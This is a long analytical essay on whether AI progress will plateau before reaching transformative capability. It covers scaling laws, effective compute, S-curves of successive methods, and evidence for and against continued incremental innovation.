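# Will AI Progress Plateau Before Transformative Capability? The Case for and Against Continued Incremental Innovation

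## What the question asks and how AI progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2010s. Developers have trained ever larger neural networks on more data with more computing power, and researchers have repeatedly changed the methods, usually without knowing in advance whether a change would work. People disagree about whether this process will produce AI that changes society as much as farming or the factory did, run out before then, or continue to yield gains more and more slowly. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about terms, because people who argue over whether AI will "plateau" often have different endpoints in mind and measure progress toward them in different ways.

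### Where the bar stands

The usual endpoint in this debate is transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, roughly defines this as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because applying this definition takes a lot of judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which AI can meet in any of three ways. AI systems could be able to do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then transforms the world. They could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself drive the transition.

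Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so it need not match people at every task. A system that sped up science as much as the industrial revolution sped up technology would qualify even if it did most other jobs badly. Artificial general intelligence is a stricter idea, usually meaning a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can.

Other authors set the bar lower or higher. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complained that readers hear "fourth industrial revolution" and picture something far too small. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment over recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites writers who compare AI's effects to those of electricity, which is a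 more modest claim. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reserves the term for machines that perform every economically valuable task better than humans, without help. AI that did half the world's paid work would fall short of that definition but meet Karnofsky's. His rough version suits the plateau question best because it specifies how much has to change but not which abilities must cause the change.

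### Stalling, slowing and falling short

A plateau is a lasting near-halt in capability gains while developers are still spending money and effort on them. The definition specifies continued spending because progress could also stop if investors walked away or governments banned large training runs, even if existing methods could still produce substantial gains. A slowdown is milder, with gains continuing at a lower rate than before. Even without a slowdown, AI can keep improving on trend and still fall short of transformative capability by the date a forecaster has picked, or improve mainly at things that do not amount to a transformation.

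A slowdown can delay transformative capability or prevent AI from ever reaching it. Suppose the threshold is 60 points above today's AI on some scale, and AI gains 10 points this year. At that pace, AI reaches the threshold in six years, and at half that pace, it takes twelve. But if each year's gain is 80 percent of the previous year's, the total gain approaches 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 points, so AI keeps improving but never reaches the threshold.

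*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these outcomes better than most. Written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it describes futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Progress stalls if existing methods hit fundamental limits and nobody finds an innovation on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It slows if the field matures and researchers have already made the easy gains. If it continues, AI in 2030 performs many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month, but still has trouble learning on the job and coping with messy real-world settings. Whether that counts as transformative depends on the definition used. Using information up to October 2025, the paper could not rule out any of the four scenarios. Newer models have since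 passed the level at which AI remains in its stall scenario.

Other sources combine the categories. The think tank CFG has a "Plateau" scenario in which AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. This combines a claim about the pace of progress with a claim about the level of capability, but either could be true without the other. AI could stop improving after it had transformed the economy, or it could improve for decades and stay narrow. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its futures by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off, with no separate group for a halt.

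### How a language model is made

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. These are neural networks with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to give the right token a higher probability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes this as training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor of data. He thinks most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

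The standard score for this stage is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text that developers held out of its training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 1 gives zero. The model's overall loss is the average over all the tokens in the test text, and a lower loss means better prediction.

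In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and developers reward good answers or completed work. Hobbs and colleagues expect the fastest progress where a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, and that it has no effect on pretraining loss.

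That independence limits what we can learn from the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that the loss misses at least half the picture, and that scores from different model families are hard to compare because developers split text into tokens differently and use different data. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates the missing part using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks, or standardized tests. Among reasoning models with publicly available weights, scores at a fixed pretraining loss rose 52 percent as fast as scores at the frontier of such models, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' closed models behave similarly, a flat loss curve would not prove that progress had plateaued.

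A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability, benchmarks included, has units of equal size, so progress across the same series of models can look exponential on one measure and flat on another.

Three inputs drive improvement in both stages. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it has more than quadrupled each year since 2010 for frontier models. Data includes text, worked solutions and practice problems, and has grown about 2.6-fold a year. Algorithms are the network designs, optimizers (rules for adjusting the parameters) and training methods. Developers can also use more compute when running a model, letting it reason for longer before it answers.

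### What more compute buys

Pretraining loss falls with compute in a regular way, which researchers summarize in a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(-a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute is used, because a writer's next word can't be predicted with certainty. The rest of the loss, L − E, is the *reducible* loss. The constant A sets its scale, and the exponent a, a small positive number, sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

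For two training runs with compute C1 and C2, dividing one reducible loss by the other makes A drop out:

(L2 − E) / (L1 − E) = (C2 / C1)^(-a)

So cutting reducible loss by a given percentage always takes the same multiple of compute, wherever one starts. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists a floor of 1.69 and an exponent of about 0.154 for the 2022 Chinchilla study. A model with a loss of 2.19 is 0.50 above that floor. Cutting the 0.50 by 10 percent, to 0.45, takes 0.9^(-1/0.154), or about twice the compute. The next 10 percent cut, to 0.405, takes another doubling. Halving the reducible loss from 0.50 to 0.25 takes about 90 times the compute and lowers the total loss only from 2.19 to 1.94.

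Equal absolute reductions in reducible loss require increasingly large multiples of compute, because each is a larger share of the loss that remains. Going from 0.50 to 0.40 takes about 4 times as much compute, from 0.40 to 0.30 takes 6.5 times as much, and from 0.30 to 0.20 takes 14 times as much. Steady progress therefore requires compute to grow exponentially. With the same exponent, reducible loss falls by about 19 percent a year if compute quadruples annually and by 10 percent if it doubles.

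Estimates of how quickly loss falls with compute depend on the loss floor, which nobody can observe directly. When the same survey refitted OpenAI's published points for GPT-4, the exponent was 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a similar, nearly twofold difference for a family of open models. Even lowering the exponent from 0.154 to 0.120 raises the compute needed to halve the reducible loss from about 90 times the original amount to about 320 times.

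The law has predicted well within its range. For example, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Still, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical rule because the slope differs between experimental regimes. The equation also doesn't determine how much practical ability a model gains from a drop in loss.

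### Putting better methods on the same scale

Researchers convert improvements in method into equivalent increases in compute so that they can compare the two. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this for techniques applied after pretraining. Researchers first measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, with and without the new technique. They then estimate C', the larger amount of compute needed to match the improved result without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C'/C. A training method that reaches the same loss with half the compute has a gain of 2. By the Chinchilla figures, using that method with the original amount of compute would cut reducible loss by 10 percent, the same as doubling compute.

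*Effective compute* is training compute, C, multiplied by the accumulated gain, G. A company that quadruples its compute and adopts a recipe with a gain of 2 raises its effective compute eightfold. In the scaling law, G·C replaces C. Because good ideas can substitute for bigger machines, much of the plateau debate is about how fast G grows and why.

G is hard to pin down because it depends on the task and the performance level chosen. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned from human ratings of its answers, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* cites image-recognition research in which using a different performance threshold changed the estimated speed of progress by a factor of ten.

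The gain can also vary with the amount of compute, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function, f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old one trained with C. Innovations whose gain changes with compute, usually upward, are scale-dependent. If an old method has an exponent of 0.12 and a new one has 0.15, and they perform equally at some small budget, then f(C) = C^0.2, with C counted in multiples of that budget. The gain is 2.5 at 100 times the budget and 6.3 at 10,000 times, without any further innovation. Davidson's definition is how much *more* compute the old method needs to match the new one, which gives 10 at 10,000 times the budget, and the two definitions agree only when the gain is constant.

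Software progress is any improvement in algorithms or data that lets a model reach a given capability with less training compute. Algorithmic progress, strictly defined, excludes improvements in data. Many writers use the second term for both, which Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI calls a misnomer, because better data may account for most of the gains. Ho guesses that software progress as a whole is about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can make progress look larger than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. That looks like a more than thirtyfold gain, but it excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and a method that needs a stronger model to copy from does not by itself advance the frontier.

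### The three positions

On the compounding view, small innovations, each uncertain on its own, will keep adding up and, together with more compute, will bring AI to transformative capability. On the stalling view, the current approach has limits that refinement and scale cannot remove, so gains will nearly stop before AI reaches that level unless someone finds a different approach. On the slowing view, progress depends so heavily on growth in compute that it will continue more slowly once that growth slows, and transformative AI will come later than the recent trend suggests.

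The disagreement is mostly empirical. The compounding view assumes that many risky ideas add up to dependable progress, and it is weaker if past gains came from a few large discoveries that might not recur. One outside check is how often other technologies have kept improving for decades, while current measurements show whether AI progress has begun to level off. If AI systems can do AI research themselves, they might make up for slower growth in compute or for ideas that are getting harder to find. Gains might also continue on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, without spreading to other work, in which case AI could stay on trend and still fall short of transformative capability.

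## The case that small innovations will keep compounding

People who hold the compounding view rarely name the discovery that will carry AI to transformative capability. They argue from how the field has worked so far: researchers have seldom known in advance which idea would matter, and progress has continued anyway. In steps, the argument runs:

1. AI has improved through a steady supply of new ideas, alongside growing compute.
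2. No single idea had to work, because researchers were always trying others.
3. The supply of ideas shows no sign of running out.
4. So the default forecast is more of the same, and anyone who expects a halt should explain what will cause it.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that the field is "constantly coming up with ideas, large and small". On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Sam Altman*), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman dismissed the search for a single big breakthrough. He quoted from memory a line by his cofounder Ilya Sutskever: "We multiply 200 medium-sized things together into one giant thing." On whether the ideas will run out, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) chose the subtitle "We're nowhere near the ceiling" for *AI researchers debate how close we are to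 recursive self-improvement*, a conversation with three researchers.

The fourth step is about the pace of progress. The conclusion that AI will become transformative also depends on the assumption that enough progress of the same kind will get it there, and some people who accept the rest of the argument reject that assumption.

### What the supply looks like

Amodei calls the ideas "compute multipliers", another name for compute-equivalent gains. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds many of them, often small ones of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. His team estimated in 2020 that algorithmic progress was worth a factor of 1.68 a year. By 2025 he guessed that the figure was about 4, though it now included hardware and efficiency. Sutskever's 200 is a figure of speech, since 200 gains of even 1.2 would multiply to more than a million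 billion.

Amodei and Altman both sell AI models, so an outside check is useful. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han took one openly published training recipe and one public text dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data were equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of better recipes to using 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times, or roughly 1.9 times a year.

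This is well below Amodei's 4, but the experiment used only public methods and very small models, which benefit little from scale-dependent innovations. Patel and Han also scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which added noise. The result supports the claim that outsiders can find real gains in the published record, although six-year totals alone don't show whether those gains arrived evenly.

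AI can keep improving even if experiments often fail, because researchers keep a change to the training recipe only if it lowers the loss on held-out text. A failed experiment uses time and compute but leaves earlier gains in place, and because gains multiply, a few successes can make up for many failures.

For small innovations to keep compounding, researchers need something worthwhile to measure. Cindy Wu wrote on X that most of the work lies in turning fuzzy concepts into targets that a model can pursue without gaming them. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that there are plenty of concrete targets besides pretraining loss, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He adds that better ways of learning tend to help across tasks. Researchers built the Transformer to beat the best translation systems, and it also proved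 good at predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on high school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them far more widely.

Both examples are famous successes, though. They show that an idea tested on one narrow task can spread, but not how many ideas improved one score and did nothing else.

### When one method takes over from another

Even a good method yields smaller gains over time. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese-language account of Patel's conversation with the three researchers, reports a small example from Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra. If a company keeps training the same base model indefinitely, the gains flatten, so companies eventually start again with a new one.

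The view that small innovations will keep compounding is compatible with every individual method reaching a plateau. On this view, each method follows an S-curve, with slow gains while researchers work out how to use it, then fast gains, then few. Newer methods start improving before older ones level off, so the combined gains keep growing.

How smooth the total looks depends on timing. Suppose each method eventually adds 10 points on some scale of capability, and its contribution by year t is

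gain(t) = 10 / (1 + e^(−2(t − m)))

where m is the year in which it is halfway there. Going from 10 to 90 percent of its total takes each method a little over two years. The table gives the combined pace, in points a year, when methods arrive at regular intervals.

| Years between methods | Average pace | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

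If a new method arrives every two years, a chart of the total looks almost like a straight line, and readers can't tell from it that every method had a ceiling. If the same methods arrive every six years, the total grows by less than a point a year about half the time, and people living through those periods would reasonably call them a plateau. A long smooth trend is therefore evidence that successors arrived on time in the past, but the next one could still be late.

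The argument also depends on later methods being worth as much as earlier ones. If each is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, the total gain has a ceiling even if new methods keep arriving on schedule. Exponential growth would require each method to add more than the last.

Recent history includes one fairly clear handover. According to Amodei, companies mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023, then turned in 2024 to reinforcement learning that trains a model to reason step by step. Because this method was new, spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 produced huge gains. At about the same time, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) wrote about the older curve in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*. He found OpenAI's GPT-4.5 only slightly better than GPT-4 on essentially every benchmark, and wondered whether ten times the money would from now on buy only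 slightly better models. The two curves overlapped, as the picture requires. But reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, so it added to the old method without replacing it, and one handover is little evidence of how long the next will take.

Some people think the intervals will shrink. The forum post *beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) says that Transformers won't reach transformative AI but may speed up the search for whatever does, and it gives a 50 percent chance that Transformers will find a better architecture by 2030. On that view, a plateau is less likely even though Transformers have a ceiling.

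### New combinations of known parts

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research mostly rewards persistence and a knack for connecting ideas from neighboring fields. In mathematics, he says, inventing group theory or topology matters far more than settling a long list of conjectures. AI companies, by contrast, care mainly about whether a new recipe trains models more efficiently or makes them smarter, and by Patel's account the last decade and a half of deep learning needed little new theory. He uses this to argue that AI systems will soon do such research themselves, but if he is right about what the work rewards, human researchers could also keep finding new methods without much new theory.

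His main example comes from the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. Previous language networks were mostly recurrent, which means they read a text one token at a time and carried a running summary forward. This made training slow, because each step had to wait for the previous one, and information from early in a long passage tended to fade. Attention lets a network use information directly from other tokens, weighted by their relevance. Researchers had added attention to recurrent translation systems about three years before the Transformer paper of 2017, and self-attention, which relates the tokens of a text to one another, appeared in between.

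Patel writes that many researchers had already seen attention as a way to train in parallel and pass information across longer sequences. The 2017 design dropped recurrence, kept attention, and added refinements such as running several attention operations side by side. Douglas hasn't finished writing up his argument, so this account of it relies on Patel's summary of their discussions.

If Douglas is right, there are probably useful combinations of known parts today that no one has tried. But the example also weakens any forecast that depends on new methods arriving on time. Many able people knew the parts, and the field still took two extra years to put them together. In the table above, two extra years between methods halve the average pace and nearly stop progress in the slowest stretch. We also know now which combination worked, while a researcher in 2015 would have had to pick it out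 from a great many that didn't.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten and was another of Patel's guests, doubts that all important advances are of this kind. As 张 reports, O'Neill separates research with a clear, measurable target from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target beforehand. His example is the origin of OpenAI's GPT models. While the AI company DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games, Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to predict the next token in a huge body of text. O'Neill credits that jump to human intuition. Patiently trying combinations at DeepMind would more likely have produced better game-playing programs, because people were measuring success at games.

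In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that tinkering will keep producing progress, but not that it will lead to general superintelligence. He expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large training jobs, which will make experiments far easier, but he does not expect the resulting models to be "dramatically different in nature". This points to a gap in the compounding argument. A thousand improvements to the current kind of model might produce a very good model of the same kind. Whether that would be transformative depends on what the model can do, which can't be inferred from the number of improvements.

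### How much room researchers see

In the September 2026 conversation, Patel asked his guests to suppose that superintelligent AI had not transformed the world by 2036, and to give the most likely technical reason. Millidge said AI might become extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or training environment, but a gap between those settings and the real world might persist. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalizes in practice.

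John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, then starts to feel dumb after a month or so. Each model catches up with humans in some areas, but its remaining weaknesses hold it back overall. Nobody knows how many more rounds there will be. O'Neill's answer was about how far the current recipe of Transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. He compared AI to Moore's law, the long trend of chips holding ever more transistors. According to 张, O'Neill said that this smooth curve depended on countless separate breakthroughs, and that AI could hit a ceiling if it needed a fundamentally new technology that current AI couldn't help invent.

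Their forecasts were still bullish. 张 reports that Schulman thought AI might surpass top human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer in three to four years, and that all three found a tenfold rise in AI researchers' productivity within two years quite credible. They work for companies that build or serve AI models and have a stake in continued progress, so their reasons for doubt may be more informative than their timelines. Those reasons also offer little support for an early halt, since only O'Neill's answer describes an outright technical ceiling. In Schulman's answer, the models keep improving, but more rounds of improvement remain than people expect.

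In March 2025, Carlini took continued progress seriously, though he had dismissed language models as toys until a few years earlier. He still believed that something fundamental would eventually get in their way, but he could not say what. He pointed out that no known physical law stops language models in the way that physical laws rule out a tower to the moon. People who predict a ceiling often make that comparison, because such a tower gets closer with every floor but will never arrive. Critics also name things they expect models never to do, but models had already done everything Carlini might once have named himself. He compared the predicted ceiling to the limits of vacuum-tube computers, since nobody could have packed a million tubes per square inch, but transistors removed the problem.

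He drew no firm forecast from this. Other technologies have run into unexpected trouble when people scaled them up by many orders of magnitude, and reinforcement learning might have been a one-off trick, or the first of several that get harder to find. He thought human-level AI within three years and a five-year plateau were both possible.

Developments that Carlini said to watch for have since supported the case for continued compounding. He said he would become much more skeptical of rapid growth if nobody showed, within a year or two, how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one. By late 2026, Patel was listing synthetic data, which is text that models generate, among the main sources of better pretraining data. Carlini also suggested that producing new knowledge might be the last barrier. Patel notes that an AI has since solved one of the Millennium Prize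 problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours.

Carlini's historical parallel for a plateau is less useful here. It isn't an example of a plateau, because NASA's funding fell before its progress stopped. The agency's share of the US federal budget rose from 0.1 percent in 1958 to about 4 percent in 1965, then halved by 1970, and nobody has walked on the moon since 1972. It is still a good warning about extending trends that depend on rising budgets.

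### Small steps and separate routes

Critics object that small innovations in technology don't compound the way small changes do in neural network training or evolution. In both of those, many small changes can produce something very different from the original. But airplanes didn't come from gradually modifying carriages, and cars didn't come from breeding better horses. The best technology for a job often comes from a separate line of work, so improving today's language models may never lead to transformative AI.

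The reply is that steady progress needs enough separate routes to improvement, each fairly small next to the total, rather than a continuous path from one design to the next. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, entrants at one stage had cut the training time 15-fold with 21 distinct innovations. Each made training about 14 percent faster on average. They touched nearly every part of the system, including the optimizer, the attention mechanism, numerical precision and ordinary code. The gains multiplied even though no smooth path connects a better optimizer to a better number format.

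Performance can also rise smoothly even when designs change abruptly. A new kind of machine usually starts out worse than the mature one it will replace, and people switch when it becomes slightly better, so a chart of the best performance available barely shows the change. Early cars were only a little better than horses. Averaging can also hide jumps. O'Neill notes that a model's success rate on one task can leap from 0.5 to 90 percent during reinforcement learning while the average over dozens of tasks climbs steadily.

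I think the reply succeeds against the claim that progress must be jerky because inventions are discrete. It is weaker against the worry about separate lines of work. If the system that matters comes from a currently unfashionable approach, most of today's spending is improving the wrong kind of system, and the good trend in language models is little help in predicting when the right kind will arrive. The number of routes also matters less if they share a bottleneck. Twenty-one innovations in a small contest take little computing power to test, but at the frontier nearly all innovations compete for the same computing power and refine models that learn by pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. A limit in either the computing power or this training method would affect many routes at once.

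## The case that the current approach will stall

People who expect a stall can accept most of the compounding argument, including that researchers keep finding improvements and that these improvements multiply. They doubt whether any number of improvements can get the current approach, pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, past its limits.

There are three arguments that the current approach will stall. First, current methods may lack something that general intelligence needs. Second, large advances may depend on rare ideas that small ones can't replace, however many there are. Third, the success of language models may have drawn so many researchers into one line of work that few remain to find the next one. Someone can accept any of these arguments without accepting the others, and different evidence would refute each.

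### Missing parts

In early 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP that merely scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, 24 experienced researchers who assessed the field for a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) concluded that AI systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously and lack the structured memory of events that people have. They also saw gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world.

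Scale might not help with continuous learning, for example. Developers normally stop adjusting a model's parameters before they release it. The released model can consult notes or earlier parts of a conversation, but its parameters don't change, even after a month of work on a project. A larger model starts the project knowing more, but it still doesn't learn the job the way a new employee does. Pretraining loss measures how good the model is at the start, so the loss could fall for years without the model getting any better at learning on the job.

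*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, bases its forecast on gaps of this kind. It expects progress to continue but to have less and less to do with models getting generally smarter, though it does not claim that pretraining will plateau. The post pictures a language model's competence as small neighborhoods around scattered points in the space of possible problems, where each point is a problem whose solution appears in the training data. This would explain why a model can do one task and fail at a very similar one, even when any person who could do the first could also do the second. On this view, more training adds more points and makes the model more widely useful, but the model still gets lost on a long project once the details stop resembling anything it has memorized.

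Some later evidence fits this picture. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got only 50.1 percent right, compared with 90.1 percent for people.

Ruthenis also made predictions specific enough to check, which is rare in this debate. The table lists the main ones, their deadlines where the post gave them, and their status in early December 2026.

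| Prediction from March 2025 | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though this might take years | End of 2025 | Late: AI mastered the hardest tier in September 2026 |
| Rival views of AI progress lose nearly all their plausibility | End of 2025 | Failed |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 bring subtle improvements and nothing that changes the field | 2029 | Looks wrong for GPT-6 |
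| Longer chains of reasoning do not lead to AI "solving" mathematics | None | Looks wrong |
| Reports of AI innovating by itself prove misleading or cherry-picked | None | Failed in mathematics |
| Reinforcement learning adds little where answers are hard to check | None | Disputed |
| Language models are useful tools, but not AGI or autonomous star engineers | 2030s | Open |
| A different approach produces AGI | 2030 to 2040 | Open |

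OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the FrontierMath result, scoring 97.6 percent on the revised hardest tier and solving the last problem there that had defeated every earlier AI, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A high score alone would be consistent with Ruthenis's prediction of "meaningless benchmark jumps". Solutions to open problems are harder to dismiss because they can't have been in the training data. Patel cites an AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem, which would be very surprising if models could only handle memorized problems and ones very similar to them.

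Ruthenis wrote that if AI solved mathematics, the other predictions in the table might no longer hold, but didn't say what would count as solving it. The mathematical results come close enough that the remaining forecasts deserve less weight than they did in 2025. Ruthenis also doubted that checking conjectures faster would produce new paradigms, because no program can easily verify that a new concept is worth having. That doubt still stands, since proving a famous conjecture doesn't settle it.

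Ruthenis also wrote that software agents break down once a codebase becomes complex enough. That claim now looks wrong if *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) is right that agents are doing valuable work in software and science. However, Benaich invests in AI companies, and "valuable work" is a fairly low standard. Language models could meet it while remaining tools, so the prediction that they will remain tools is still open.

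The best reply to this argument is that reasoning used to be on the list of missing parts. However, Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, says in IBM's *Beyond big models* that AI still struggles with fundamental reasoning tasks, and that models need to understand as well as predict. In an AAAI survey of researchers, 61.8 percent of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they work with explicit facts and rules.

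Developers instead added reinforcement learning to the language models they already had. Gemini Deep Think earned its gold-medal score working entirely in ordinary language. Competition mathematics is only one kind of reasoning, but many researchers had expected it to require a different kind of system.

Other gaps might close the same way. A commenter on Ruthenis's post compared a language model to a human genius with severe amnesia and very little ability to stay on task. Such a person would be almost useless, but the remedy would be better memory and more self-control, not more genius. If the comparison is right, developers can build the missing parts around the language model they already have. Ruthenis allows that the different approach might be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture". If a slight tweak counts as a different approach, the same future can fit both the stalling view and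 the compounding view.

The precedent is weaker for skills that are hard to score. Developers could reward reasoning because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem. Nobody has an equally easy way to score judgment over a six-month project, so tests on open-ended work are better evidence about this argument than another success in mathematics would be.

### Waiting for a large idea

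If filling one of the gaps does require an idea as large as the Transformer, the steady flow of small innovations is little help in predicting when AI will reach transformative capability. Refinements might arrive every week and improve the existing method until it nears its ceiling, but progress would then stall until someone found the larger idea. Ruthenis made this point in the discussion below the post, with the objection about carriages and airplanes.

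History gives only a rough idea of how long the wait might be. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, count three major breakthroughs: the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, the Transformer in 2017, and then large language models, whose wave they date from 2022. That makes two more in the 14 years since AlexNet, or one every seven years. If breakthroughs arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of seeing none in the next ten years is

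e^(−10/7) ≈ 0.24

or 24 percent. But two events don't pin down a rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one breakthrough every two years to one every 58 years, and the chance of a ten-year wait then lies anywhere between less than 1 percent and 84 percent. Anyone who feels sure about the date of the next large idea, early or late, didn't get that confidence from the historical record.

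Researchers also have trouble recognizing a large idea in advance. Lu and colleagues write that neither publication data nor peer reviews can reliably be used to predict which research will start the next wave. Most of the field gave up on neural networks, and only a minority of researchers pursued them for decades afterward.

Thomas Kwa, commenting on Ruthenis's post, argues that even the Transformer, which had several forerunners, was not a single large step. Kwa says a chart of how well the best models predicted text shows basically no jump when the Transformer appeared. At most, the line got steeper, and that might reflect a change in how people measured it.

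Another commenter in the discussion estimates that the Transformer sped up progress by less than a factor of two. Ruthenis expects a new approach to lead to human extinction within a year of its discovery, probably in the 2030s. If little else improved before then, progress would have to speed up about eightfold for that to happen. The commenter thinks it more likely that a somewhat different design will appear around 2027, overtake the Transformer by 2029, and make progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

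These replies do little to address the worry about a long wait for the next major innovation, because the smooth transition to the Transformer in 2017 doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had found it until 2025. How much a long wait would slow progress depends on what share of past gains came from the few largest innovations, which researchers have tried to measure.

Predicting a stall also requires a reason to expect the next large idea late rather than early, and the argument doesn't give one. Ruthenis guessed the 2030s but allowed that it could come "possibly tomorrow (but likely not tomorrow)". If progress depends on rare ideas, forecasters should widen their range of dates in both directions.

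### A narrower search

AI has more researchers than ever, which should bring the next breakthrough sooner, but they explore fewer directions when they converge on one approach. Lu and colleagues argue that researchers build a new breakthrough by combining ideas that the previous one did not absorb. A field that converges completely on one approach may therefore use up the ideas it needs for the next breakthrough.

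To test this, they analyzed about 7.2 million computer-science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each year's attention was spread over them. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords get nearly all the mentions. It stayed flat until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. Over the same eight years, AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40 percent to more than 55 percent. The researchers also recorded 918,862 cases in which an author's main subfield changed, and about 54 percent of those moves ended in AI.

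Lu and colleagues then treated each noun in the abstracts as an idea. A noun joins the count once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and it drops out after three years without meeting that standard. After each breakthrough, the number of active nouns climbed toward a higher ceiling and then fell, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. In the current wave, the count has started to bend downward before reaching the new ceiling, though they say the period since 2022 is too short for a definite claim. They found a similar cycle in structural biology after two advances in determining protein shapes, cryo-electron microscopy and the AI system AlphaFold.

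None of this measures how well AI works. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a noun is not a scientific concept, since researchers can describe a new method in old words and a fashionable term can spread without any discovery behind it. The data also leave out much of the unpublished research inside companies, a major omission because companies build the frontier models. Models can improve quickly on a few ideas, and having many ideas doesn't guarantee fast improvement. Language models improved enormously between 2017 and 2025, while researchers' attention narrowed.

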